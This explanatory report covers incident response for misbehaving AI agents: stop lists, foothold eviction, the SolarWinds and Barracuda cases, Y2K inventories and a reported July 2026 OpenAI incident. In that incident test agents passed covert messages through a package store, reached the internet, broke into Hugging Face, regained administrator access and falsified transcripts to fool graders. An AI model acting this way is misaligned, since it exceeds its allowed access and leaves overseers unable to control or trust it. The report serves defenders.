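Factory workers usually begin a lockout on a machine that is not hurting anyone, so they have time to shut it down before isolating it. The technician's agent, however, is already entering wrong payments, so she should disable the account first and then return to the top of the list.

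### Sending the test invoice

The test invoice takes the place of the start button. It might be for one cent, payable to an invented supplier, so that a payment would do no harm. The technician emails it to the invoice mailbox and waits ten minutes, well beyond the email provider's maximum notification delay.

She should judge the result by the signs on the list, which are processes, failed logins and model calls. Payments are not a useful sign because both keys are disabled, so none would appear even if the mailbox had started a new coordinator. She leaves the machine on during the trial because, with it off, finding none of these signs would not show whether the mailbox can still start a coordinator.

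The company also has to know that the test works. If the mail system treats the message as spam, no run will start, whether or not the subscription still exists. A colleague should send the same invoice while the agent is on and confirm that it starts a run.

Afterwards the technician deletes the test invoice, just as the factory worker returns the control to "off". If the invoice were left in place, the agent might try to pay the invented supplier when it restarts. If the developer later runs the agent to test a repair, somebody has to go through the stop list again, because even a short run can queue new work.

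### Where an agent differs from a press

A press gets a new energy source only when someone adds one, which happens occasionally, as with the spliced power line. An agent can schedule new jobs itself, several times an hour, so a yearly inspection is far too rare and a list of individual items can be wrong by the afternoon. The company can reduce this problem by listing places to clear instead of items to remove. "Turn off every job in the service account's schedule" covers a job the agent added this morning, whereas "turn off the nightly job" does not. The list still fails if the agent put the new job in a place it doesn't include.

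The person who locks out a press will put their own hands inside it, so they also have a stronger reason to be careful than the technician, who risks the company's money and an unpleasant evening. If workers skip lockout when their lives depend on it, office staff will probably skip a stop list too, unless they practise it or the software requires it before they can close the incident.

The trial also proves less for an agent than for a machine. Even in a factory it is imperfect, because pressing the button that turns a mixer's paddles would not test the door. The test invoice checks only the route from the mailbox, and waiting until after 02:00 checks the retry and the nightly job. Neither would reveal a trigger due next month or a webhook that nobody happened to call during the trial.

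The lock, here the disabled account, is the technician's best protection against such a trigger. If a forgotten quarterly job starts a coordinator in December, the coordinator will fail to log in, and the failed login will reveal the job. She should therefore keep the old account disabled for at least the longest interval between runs of any job the company schedules, and give the repaired agent a new account.

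## Removing every foothold after a break-in

The invoice agent's stop list works because nothing on it resists being shut down. An intruder who breaks into the company's network usually tries to keep access, and may leave several footholds in places the technician doesn't normally check.

A foothold is anything left in a system that lets an intruder or a stray agent return, such as an extra administrator account, a copied key or a scheduled job. Eviction means removing every foothold. A missed foothold can do more harm than a missed trigger, because an intruder who returns through it can plant more footholds.

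### Scoping, containment and eviction

Responders first find out what the intruder has reached and left behind, which is called scoping. Containment limits what the intruder can do in the meantime, for example by cutting a machine off from the network. *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cyber Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025), a guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), treats containing an incident and eradicating it as separate outcomes. Containment leaves every foothold in place, so the intruder could resume the break-in if the team stopped there.

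According to CISA's *Federal Government Cybersecurity Incident and Vulnerability Response Playbooks* (2024), agencies should account for every means of persistent access before they start eradication. That requires a complete list of those means, and no agency can be sure it has one.

The SolarWinds break-in shows that closing an intruder's way in may not remove the intruder. In December 2020 investigators discovered that intruders had hidden a back door in updates to Orion, a network management program made by SolarWinds. CISA ordered federal agencies to disconnect Orion immediately, which closed the original way in. But in some networks the intruders had already gained other access, including the ability to forge logins to Microsoft's cloud services. CISA didn't publish its eviction guidance for those networks until May 2021. The guidance divides the work into steps before, during and after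 eviction, and requires an agency to disconnect its network from the internet for three to five days so that the intruder can't replace footholds as staff remove them.

In July 2025 CISA released the free Eviction Strategies Tool. Responders enter what they have learned about an intruder's methods, and the tool assembles a plan from a database of countermeasures. This makes the team less likely to forget a step, but the plan can address only methods the team has noticed.

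### The chance of missing nothing

Suppose an intruder has left 22 footholds, and responders have a 95% chance of finding each one, independently of the others. The chance that they find them all is:

0.95^22 ≈ 0.32

Responders will probably miss at least one foothold, and on average they will miss 1.1. To have a 95% chance of missing none, they would need about a 99.8% chance of finding each one.

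A second search helps, but how much depends on whether it has the same blind spots as the first.

| Search | Chance of finding each foothold | Chance of missing none of the 22 |
|---|---|---|
| One search | 95% | 32% |
| A second search that finds half of what the first missed | 97.5% | 57% |
| A second search, equally good and fully independent | 99.75% | 95% |

If all 22 footholds were administrator accounts on one system, a list of accounts might reveal them all. An intruder who uses several methods is harder to evict, because responders may never think to look for one of them.

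The 95% figure is also generous for a skilled intruder. CISA's testers attacked two organisations that had asked for an assessment. Bennet (2026) reports in *CISA Rolls Out Red Team Advisory to Sharpen Cyber Defense Practices* that security staff at one never noticed, although the testers broke into several workstations and moved on to other systems. Staff at the other caught the first attempt and part of what followed. Two organisations are too few to give a detection rate, but the first would not have known that it needed to search for footholds.

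### Acting at once or mapping first

Responders who find one foothold can remove it immediately or leave it in place while they look for the rest. Removing it limits the damage but warns the intruder, who may switch to a foothold nobody has found and delete evidence of the others. If responders wait, the damage continues, and the intruder may add footholds faster than responders can list them.

A rough calculation helps. Let h be the harm per hour while the intruder remains, m the hours that mapping takes, and R the cost if the intruder returns. Let q₁ be the chance of a complete eviction now and q₂ the chance after mapping. Acting at once is better if:

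h × m > (q₂ − q₁) × R

Suppose 48 hours of mapping would raise the chance of a complete eviction from 32% to 57%. If an agent is entering $2,000 of wrong payments an hour and its return would cost $100,000, waiting costs $96,000 and saves an average of $25,000, so responders should act at once. If a spy is doing $500 of harm an hour but their return would cost $1 million, waiting costs $24,000 and saves an average of $250,000, so responders should finish mapping first. Responders won't know these numbers accurately during an incident, but they can usually tell whether the harm is happening quickly or slowly.

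Containment can reduce the harm from waiting, and it doesn't always need a good inventory. In FedTech's *How Idaho National Laboratory Turned a Cyberattack Into a Zero-Trust Roadmap* (2026), the laboratory's security chief, Robert Roser, describes a break-in through an application in the internet-facing part of its network. The laboratory had no inventory of the applications there. Staff noticed the intruders within 24 hours and disconnected the whole zone in about 36. This cut off every application in the zone, but it would not have removed anything the intruders had already planted elsewhere.

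Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA Urges Critical Infrastructure Providers to Make Plans to Remain Operational* quotes Duncan Greatwood, who runs the security company Xage, as warning that isolating a network zone is not enough without controls inside it. CISA's Matthew Rogers also says operators cannot know whether their isolation plans work until they have tested them on the whole system, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Preps CI Fortify Recovery Guidance, Urges Testing*.

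Containing an agent can be even harder, because it often works through several outside services. Participants at a May 2026 NIST workshop warned that isolating one machine may not stop a compromised agent, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*. They also warned that agent failures may develop faster than people can react, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*.

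The technician should therefore contain a misbehaving agent before listing its footholds. Besides disabling its account, she can pause the virtual machine, which preserves its processes and memory for later inspection. She can then spend two days on the list with much less risk.

### Why responders rebuild or replace

Responders who wipe a machine and reinstall its software remove the footholds on it without having to find each one. They still need a list of the compromised machines, but it is shorter than a list of footholds. If the 22 footholds are on four machines, and responders have a 95% chance of identifying each machine, the chance of removing every foothold rises from 32% to 81% (0.95^4).

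Barracuda, an American security company, went further in 2023 and replaced its customers' hardware. In May it discovered that intruders had been using an unknown flaw in its email-filtering appliance since at least October 2022. Barracuda patched the flaw within days and sent out a script to remove the intruders' access. On June 6 it told customers with affected appliances to replace them immediately, whatever patches they had installed.

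The patch closed the way in but could not remove what the intruders had already planted. Mandiant, the security company that investigated, found that the intruders responded to the clean-up by changing their malware and adding more ways to keep their access. About 5% of the active appliances showed known signs of a break-in, but this figure would have missed any appliance with only unknown signs.

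Mandiant later found that some of the intruders' software could hide in an appliance's saved settings, so restoring those settings to a new appliance could infect it. Attaching the invoice agent's old disk to a new virtual machine carries the same risk.

Responders can replace credentials in the same way. In May 2026, CISA's cloud keys appeared in a contractor's public code repository. Bennet (2026) reports in *CISA Shares Cyber Incident Lessons to Strengthen Federal Network Defense* that CISA replaced all administrator credentials in all its environments. It therefore didn't have to work out which ones a stranger might have copied, but it did need to know where all its administrator credentials were.

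### OpenAI's clean-ups in July 2026

OpenAI had to remove what its own agents had left behind. During cybersecurity tests in isolated environments, agents used a shared store of software packages to leave each other messages and reach the internet. Some broke into Hugging Face between July 11 and July 13. The detailed chronology OpenAI published shows what responders knew at each stage.

| Date | What happened |
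|---|---|
| June 27 | An alert led responders to a test whose agents were misusing the package store. On-call staff advised that the test did not have to stop. |
| July 5–6 | After the store failed, responders found an unauthorised account and other changes. They took the store offline, cancelled the agents' credentials and opened a rebuilt store. |
| July 8 | Agents reached the internet by a new route. |
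| July 19 | Agents in another test regained administrator access from material that earlier agents had left behind. |
| July 20 | Responders ended six pods, removed 22 administrator accounts and disabled 311 repositories, all within a few hours. |
| July 23 | By this date, OpenAI had reports that all workloads of the model family were shut down. |
| July 25 | OpenAI stopped all training and use of the main model involved and of models derived from it. |
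| July 29 | OpenAI shut down one more checkpoint from the family. |

On June 27, responders had found the right test and knew that its agents were exchanging messages, but they wrongly decided to leave it running. A team inside OpenAI had noticed similar behaviour in late May. Yet when responders cleaned up the store in July, the leaders in charge of incident response did not know that the messages existed or understand why they mattered. People in different teams therefore already had parts of the list.

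#### New routes and leftovers

A better search for footholds would not have prevented the agents' return on July 8. They used a flaw that nobody at OpenAI knew about, so no list of footholds could have included it. The rebuilt store had been open for about 47 hours by then, and OpenAI had restarted its cybersecurity tests only the day before. Tighter limits on what the agents could reach, or a longer pause, might have helped.

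The return on July 19 did depend on leftover material, which agents from a different model and a separate test found in a part of the store that anyone on the network could read. The material probably dated from around July 13, when earlier agents first obtained the same kind of access, so the July 5 clean-up could not have removed it. Responders missed it because they didn't yet know about the second break-in. The earlier agents need not have planned anyone's return, since material they stored for their own use gave the later agents a way in.

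Rebuilding the store also left the models unchanged. The agents that started a new message system on July 8 came from a model that OpenAI had trained while the old system was in use. OpenAI found that training had rewarded this kind of improvised communication, which probably made the agents more likely to try it again. Removing footholds such as accounts and files doesn't remove a learned habit.

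#### What the July 20 clean-up covered

The pods, accounts and repositories add up to 339 items, but OpenAI does not say how many the agents had created, so the total doesn't show how complete the list is. OpenAI says it removed "known footholds" and reinstalled machines it knew were compromised. It also began rebuilding the whole cluster, its database and its storage, and later removed the package store from that research environment. Rebuilding protects better because it also removes any footholds on those systems that are not among the 339 items.

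Some of the items were outside OpenAI's systems. The agents had stored files and credentials in a customer's account at another company, and responders found the account by tracing one of those files. Hugging Face then reported that its investigators had already seen the same account, the address of OpenAI's package store and some of the same stolen credentials.

The list of models was even harder to complete. If every workload of the family had stopped by July 23, it is unclear what OpenAI had left to stop on July 25. The first report may have defined "workload" more narrowly or left out derived models. The checkpoint found on July 29 had little traffic, so it would have been easy to overlook in a list sorted by usage. A company that wants to withdraw a model needs a record of every saved version, every copy and every model trained from it.

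#### Stopping tests by type

OpenAI is developing a tool to find and halt tests across the company by workload type, agent type or task. Responders could then stop thousands of runs without listing them. The tool will depend on labels, so it could miss a run with no label or the wrong one. OpenAI should test it by planting some badly labelled runs.

OpenAI now also gives staff 30 minutes to check an alert from the monitors that read its agents' reasoning. If they cannot establish in that time that the alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity. Under a rule like this, the test that responders found on June 27 would probably have stopped that day.

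### How far the transcripts can be trusted

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) shows the limits of reading transcripts to find out what agents left behind. Two staff members of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI. They studied about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files, mostly from July 7 to July 13.

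OpenAI supplied a broader set of transcripts after the investigators pointed out gaps in an earlier one, but a small fraction of the relevant activity was still missing. The analysis also covered only agents that had used the message system, about 1,200 of the tens of thousands that OpenAI had launched. An agent that left something behind without using that system would not appear in the analysis.

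In roughly 7% of the transcripts that METR evaluated, the agent had also falsified some part, for example so that the transcript showed a different command from the one that ran. That would be about 90 transcripts if the figure covers all 1,300. The falsified parts that METR saw were small. But the true share could be higher, because a well-made falsification is hard to notice and the investigators had to leave much of the reading to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable.

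OpenAI reports that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors see. METR did not check this account, and its own finding may concern different records. Both say the agents were mainly trying to fool the automatic scoring of their tests. Agents trying to hide footholds from responders would have had more reason to falsify the log entries that could reveal those footholds.

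A list of footholds should start from records that the agent cannot write. For example, the system that holds the administrator accounts can list every account and its creation date, regardless of what the agent's transcript shows. TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, by a co-founder of the security company Mitiga, similarly advises companies to treat an agent's report about itself as a claim rather than as evidence.

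METR's investigation did not cover OpenAI's clean-up. CrowdStrike, which OpenAI hired, helped validate the main findings, but OpenAI does not claim that CrowdStrike or anyone else confirmed that no footholds remained.

### The US practices of October 2026

On October 16, 2026, NIST, CISA and the National Security Agency (NSA) published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training*, which sets out ten voluntary practices for incidents of this kind. "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for AI. The practices are mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents on long tasks with little supervision, though they may also apply to companies that deploy such agents.

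The practices call for operators to map and restrict the ways an agent could persist before anything goes wrong, according to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*. The agencies single out copying a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and running a model where nobody monitors it. An agent that did either could keep running after the company had shut down every run it knew about.

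During an incident, operators should shut down the affected runs automatically, pause similar agents and investigate whether they were involved. They should revoke the credentials the agents accessed, rebuild compromised environments and close hidden communication channels. People should verify the key facts, and models from outside the agent's own family should cross-check them.

Pausing similar agents is good advice, but operators have to decide what counts as similar. The agents that regained access at OpenAI on July 19 ran on a different model from the one behind the Hugging Face attack, so pausing only the attacking model's agents would have missed them. Pausing every agent that can reach the same systems would be safer.

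To recover, operators should rebuild from verified copies of the model's weights, the harness, the containers and the tool settings. Before restarting, they should check that monitoring, network limits and shutdown mechanisms work, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*. They can also replay the incident to see whether the new controls would have caught it. On July 7, a replay of the earlier break-in would have tested only the old route, so operators who replay an incident should also look for new routes.

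Under the practices, operators should also recover in a way that does not reinforce the behaviour behind the incident or make it harder to detect. This addresses the habits that survived OpenAI's first rebuild. Finally, operators should record what risk they accept when they restart. They usually cannot know that every foothold has gone, so recording the risk is more honest than certifying that none remain.

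The Mitiga co-founder points out that the practices recommend monitoring the model, the harness, the machine and the network, but leave out the accounts and tokens through which an agent acts. His company sells incident response services, so he has a commercial interest in the subject, but OpenAI's clean-up supports his point. Responders there had to remove 22 administrator accounts, and a log of newly created accounts would have been an obvious place to find them.

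NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), announced on November 2, outlines plans to update the guide by Nelson and colleagues. According to MeriTalk, NIST is considering one part for cyberattacks on AI systems and another for misuse and malfunctions. Responders may need both parts to evict an intruder, because an outsider can use a foothold that a malfunctioning agent left behind.

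## Taking inventory of a whole economy: the Y2K repairs

OpenAI's responders searched one company's systems. In the late 1990s, organisations worldwide had to search theirs at the same time, because much of their software would mishandle dates from January 1, 2000 onward. People called the fault Y2K, short for "year 2000".

### Two missing digits

For decades, programmers had saved storage by recording only the last two digits of the year. GAO's *Year 2000 Computing Crisis* (1997), a guide for federal agencies, explains that a computer using this format cannot distinguish 2000 from 1900. Suppose a pension program calculates ages by subtracting the year of birth from the current year. In 1999 it calculates that a woman born in 1934 is 65 (99 − 34). In 2000 it calculates her age as −34 (00 − 34) and may stop her pension.

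Such a line is easy to correct once a programmer has found it. But many government systems were 20 to 25 years old and poorly documented, and some of their programs had millions of lines. Nobody could tell from a system's name whether it used dates, so the repairs had to begin with a list of every system.

The list also had to include equipment that few people thought of as computers. *Progress on Year 2000 Conversion* (1998), a report by the White House budget office (OMB), warns that lifts, heating systems and medical devices contain chips that often use the date, for example to schedule maintenance. The New York Review of Books put the number of such chips at about 50 billion worldwide and called it nearly impossible to find out how many had the fault.

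### The five phases

GAO divided the work into five phases:

1. **Awareness:** managers learn about the problem and put somebody in charge.
2. **Assessment:** staff list the systems and decide which to deal with first.
3. **Renovation:** programmers convert, replace or retire each system.
4. **Validation:** testers check the repairs. GAO expected this to take more than a year and perhaps over half the budget.
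5. **Implementation:** the agency puts the repaired systems back into service.

Agencies took the inventory in the second phase. For each system, they had to record its owner, the work that depended on it, its programming languages and operating software, and every other system it exchanged data with. They also had to record whether they still had the source code, the text that programmers edit, because nobody could repair the program without it. Telephone exchanges and building controls needed a separate plan because the IT department usually didn't manage them.

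By the end of August 1997, only 12 of the 24 largest agencies had finished this phase, and the other 12 accounted for about 70% of the expected cost. The Navy took until December, six months longer than planned, according to Route Fifty's *Navy needs cohesive strategy for year 2000 fixes, GAO report says* (1998). The Navy's chief information officer had five full-time staff to oversee repairs to more than 2,000 systems and 300,000 computers. The Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem's *Y2K Aftermath* (2000) reports that many organisations had no inventory or found that theirs was inaccurate. Before Y2K, the Defense Department did not know how many critical systems it had.

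GAO did not expect agencies to have time to repair everything, so it told them to sort their systems into those they must fix, those they should fix, and those that could wait. Agencies also had to consider when each system would fail, which could be long before 2000. A program for five-year loans, for example, would first have to handle the year "00" in 1995.

### A list that shrank by a quarter

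From 1997, the budget office, OMB, made agencies report every quarter on their mission-critical systems, the ones they could not do their main work without. The first report listed 7,649 such systems (Ferris, *Year 2000 Fix on Schedule*, 1997), and the second listed 8,562 (Route Fifty, *OMB cracks 2000 whip, might suspend IT funds*, 1997). A compliant system handles dates correctly on both sides of the year 2000.

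| Date of agencies' reports | Mission-critical systems | Change | Compliant |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 1997 | 7,649 | | 21% |
| August 1997 | 8,562 | +913 | 19% |
| November 1997 | 8,589 | +27 | 27% |
| February 1998 | 7,850 | −739 | 35% |
| May 1998 | 7,336 | −514 | 40% |
| August 1998 | 7,343 | +7 | 50% |
| November 1998 | 6,696 | −647 | 61% |
| February 1999 | 6,399 | −297 | 79% |

In August 1997 the share of systems that were compliant fell because agencies had listed 913 more systems, while the number of compliant systems stayed about the same. This measure therefore made agencies look worse for searching thoroughly, and they could look better by shortening their lists.

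Between November 1997 and February 1999, the list lost 2,190 systems, about a quarter of the total. Most of the decline was reclassification. OMB (1998) attributes the drop of 739 to senior managers who "refined their lists", and its next report explains the drop of 514 in much the same way. These two drops make up 57% of the decline. The drop of 647 probably had the same cause, since Route Fifty's *As SBA finishes date code work, OMB lauds federal 2000 progress* (1998) describes it as agencies concentrating on their most important systems. Including it would bring the share to 87%.

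The totals also don't show how many systems agencies were still discovering. In the quarter when the list shrank by 739, the Federal Aviation Administration found another 101 critical systems, according to Route Fifty's *OMB pushes year 2000 cost estimate up by $785 million* (1998). Agencies must therefore have removed at least 840 from the list.

Reclassification accounted for less than half of the early progress. In November 1997, OMB counted 2,296 compliant systems, or 27% of the list at the time. Those systems would have made up 29% of February's shorter list, but agencies reported 35% compliance that month. At the Department of Health and Human Services, reclassification lowered the compliant share. The overall effect was larger by February 1999, when OMB (1999) reported 79% compliance. The systems compliant by then would have made up 59% of the list at its longest. Agencies were still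 repairing the systems they had removed from the list, but as a lower priority.

Some claims of progress were wrong. Umpleby relays a consultant's account of managers who counted a system as "done" once they had signed a contract for its repair. Independent checks also found faults in systems that agencies had reported as compliant. In 1999 OMB began asking for progress reports on individual critical systems instead of totals, according to Nextgov's *OMB refines Y2K reporting requirements* (1999).

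Two weeks before the deadline, 99.9% of the critical systems were ready, according to Government Executive's *Agencies are 99.9 percent ready for year 2000* (1999). This figure covers only the systems that agencies had listed.

### Suppliers who did not reply

An agency could not inspect the software inside a scanner or a lift, so it had to ask the manufacturer. In January 1998 the health department wrote to more than 16,000 makers of medical and laboratory equipment. By May it had about 1,600 replies, many from companies that made nothing electronic. The government's landlords did better, with typical response rates of 50% to 70%.

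Many suppliers kept quiet because they feared that customers would use their answers in a lawsuit, according to OMB's August 1998 report. That October, Congress passed the Year 2000 Information and Readiness Disclosure Act, which limited the liability of companies that shared information in good faith. A second law, in July 1999, discouraged frivolous lawsuits over Y2K failures.

Reporting duties also put pressure on organisations. OMB ranked agencies publicly in three tiers and made the weaker ones report monthly. The Energy Department withheld IT money from a programme whose managers would not certify adequate progress. The Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates financial markets, reminded listed companies that its disclosure rules covered Y2K, but this was less effective at first. The U.S. Senate committee's 1999 report calls the disclosures of March 1998 disappointing and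 notes that some companies left out Y2K because they considered it immaterial.

### Planning for the systems they would miss

OMB required a summary of the contingency plan for any critical system that was behind schedule in two consecutive reports or would miss the government's target of March 1999. It also recommended contingency plans for work that depended on repaired systems, because most repairs would not be tested by real 2000 dates until that year arrived. New York, for example, planned to keep running a food programme for mothers and young children by hand until August 2000.

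In November 1999 John Koskinen, who led the president's Y2K council, told Congress that "not every system will be fixed" (International Information Programs, *Y2K Council Chairman Koskinen on Year-end Preparations*, 1999). Many organisations kept extra staff on duty over the New Year to deal with failures.

This precedent is useful to anyone with an incomplete list of agents. A contingency plan can help even when the failure comes from something nobody listed, because it can start from the work that must continue or the harm that must not happen. The technician took this approach when she disabled the accounting keys before she had found every trigger.

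### What failed in January 2000

The Senate committee collected hundreds of reported failures, none of which caused serious disruption. It could not verify each one or confirm that Y2K was the cause. The failures had several different causes, and a better inventory would have prevented only some of them:

- Some shops charged customers' cards twice because they had not installed a free update to their payment software. The supplier knew about the fault, but its repair had not reached every copy.
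- A ground station for American intelligence satellites failed shortly after midnight GMT. The Defense Department had almost certainly listed a system this important, so its repair or testing was probably at fault.
- In Manatee County, Florida, 20,000 customers got their utility bills a month late because changes intended as Y2K repairs had introduced new errors.
- In Delaware, 800 slot machines shut down after reading the date as January 1, 1900. Equipment like this was easy to leave off a list of computers.

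A Korean apartment building lost its heating, and an Italian court's system erased its records for 1999. Surveys found computer failures at about 5% of private companies in Britain.

The true number of failures is unknown because organisations had no reason to publicise them. The committee counted 32 countries that reported no incidents to the international Y2K centre, although reliable news services had reported incidents in those countries.

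January 1 was a test of every system at once, including those that nobody had listed. But a system missing from a list would reveal itself only if it had the fault:

expected failures = systems missed × share with the fault

In late 1998, experts expected 2% to 3% of embedded chips to fail. Tests a year later suggested 0.001%. Among 5,000 chips that a factory had overlooked, the expected number of failures would be 100 to 150 at the earlier rates but only 0.05 at the later one. A factory could therefore have missed thousands of chips and had no failures, so the lack of serious failures at the New Year is poor evidence that the inventories were complete.

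### Whether it was worth the money

Federal agencies' estimate of the government's Y2K costs tripled from $2.8 billion in 1997 to $8.4 billion in December 1999. For the whole country, the Senate committee cites estimates of about $100 billion from the Commerce Department, $134 billion from the research firm IDC, and $150 billion to $225 billion from Gartner. For the world, it cites $320 billion from IDC and $500 billion from a *Newsweek* journalist. Organisations had no common way to count these costs, and many assumed one dollar per line of code.

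*The Y2K scare* (Quiggin, 2005) argues that most of the spending was unproductive or at least misdirected. The best evidence is that countries such as Italy, Spain and Russia spent less per person than the United States and also avoided serious disruption. If the danger had been as great as American officials feared, neglected systems in those countries should have caused far more trouble.

The Senate committee, which judged the spending necessary, offers several replies. Those countries relied less on computers. Countries that started late could use tools and experience from elsewhere, and they may have done more work in the last two months of 1999 than anyone realised. Multinational companies repaired their own foreign sites and pushed host countries to prepare. Some organisations set their computers' clocks back, which postponed the problem cheaply.

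These explanations are plausible, but the committee offered them after its predictions for other countries had proved too gloomy. It had also spent two years urging people to act, so it was partly judging its own work. Some people inside the repair projects had a reason to let the alarm continue. Umpleby describes a British manager who expected only small effects but did not tell his superiors, because he needed their support for the changes.

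*Rankin On Thursday* (Rankin, 2000) argues that the benefits of the repairs exceeded the costs. Many organisations replaced ageing systems or documented them for the first time, though the Commerce Department thought some of the spending only brought forward purchases that organisations would have made anyway. But companies could have bought new computers without a worldwide alarm, so these benefits justify only part of the cost.

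The federal figures suggest that whether the repairs were worthwhile depends on the type of system. In August 1998, 3,692 of the 7,343 critical systems were ready, and just over half of those had never had the fault, according to CBS News. Agencies therefore believed that nearly three-quarters of their critical systems needed work. Some would only have printed a wrong date, but leaving them all alone would have been reckless. The case for searching for chips is much weaker because so few of them failed. Small businesses were probably sensible to wait for a failure and then repair it. Quiggin notes in *Y2K*, written 25 years later, that this conclusion appears even in an American report that praised the repairs.

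He also points out that almost no serious peer-reviewed research compared the costs and benefits of the different approaches. Researchers could have left a random sample of unimportant systems unrepaired and counted the failures, but they needed to set this up before January 2000.

### Why agents are harder to list

The Y2K inventories were manageable partly because everybody had the same deadline. No manager could postpone it, and Congress could ask every agency the same question every quarter. Companies have no such deadline for listing their AI agents, so they can keep putting it off.

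Y2K programmers also knew what to look for. They could search for two-digit years and test a system by setting its clock forward. No similar test shows whether a program contains an agent, and an agent can avoid showing the signs that discovery tools check for.

Once an agency had repaired a system and checked its later changes, that system stayed repaired. The agency could also require new purchases to be Y2K compliant, so the remaining work shrank. A list of agents, however, goes out of date almost immediately. Federal agencies listed at most 8,589 critical systems, while the invoice company's one agent starts 21,460 runs a year.

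Missing one item also has different consequences. An agency that overlooked one system in a hundred could still have the other 99 working, but if the technician overlooks one trigger, the whole agent may restart. Triage by importance therefore needs adjusting for agents. A forgotten test agent does no useful work, but it belongs near the top of the list if its key can make payments.

A company could create its own deadline by announcing that every existing API key will stop working on April 1 and giving new keys only to programs with a registry entry. Owners would have a reason to register their programs, and failed logins would expose any program that nobody had registered. The company would need extra staff that day, as in January 2000, and would have to keep watching until July for failed logins from quarterly jobs. It could repeat this every year, but the change would not affect agents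 that use an employee's login.
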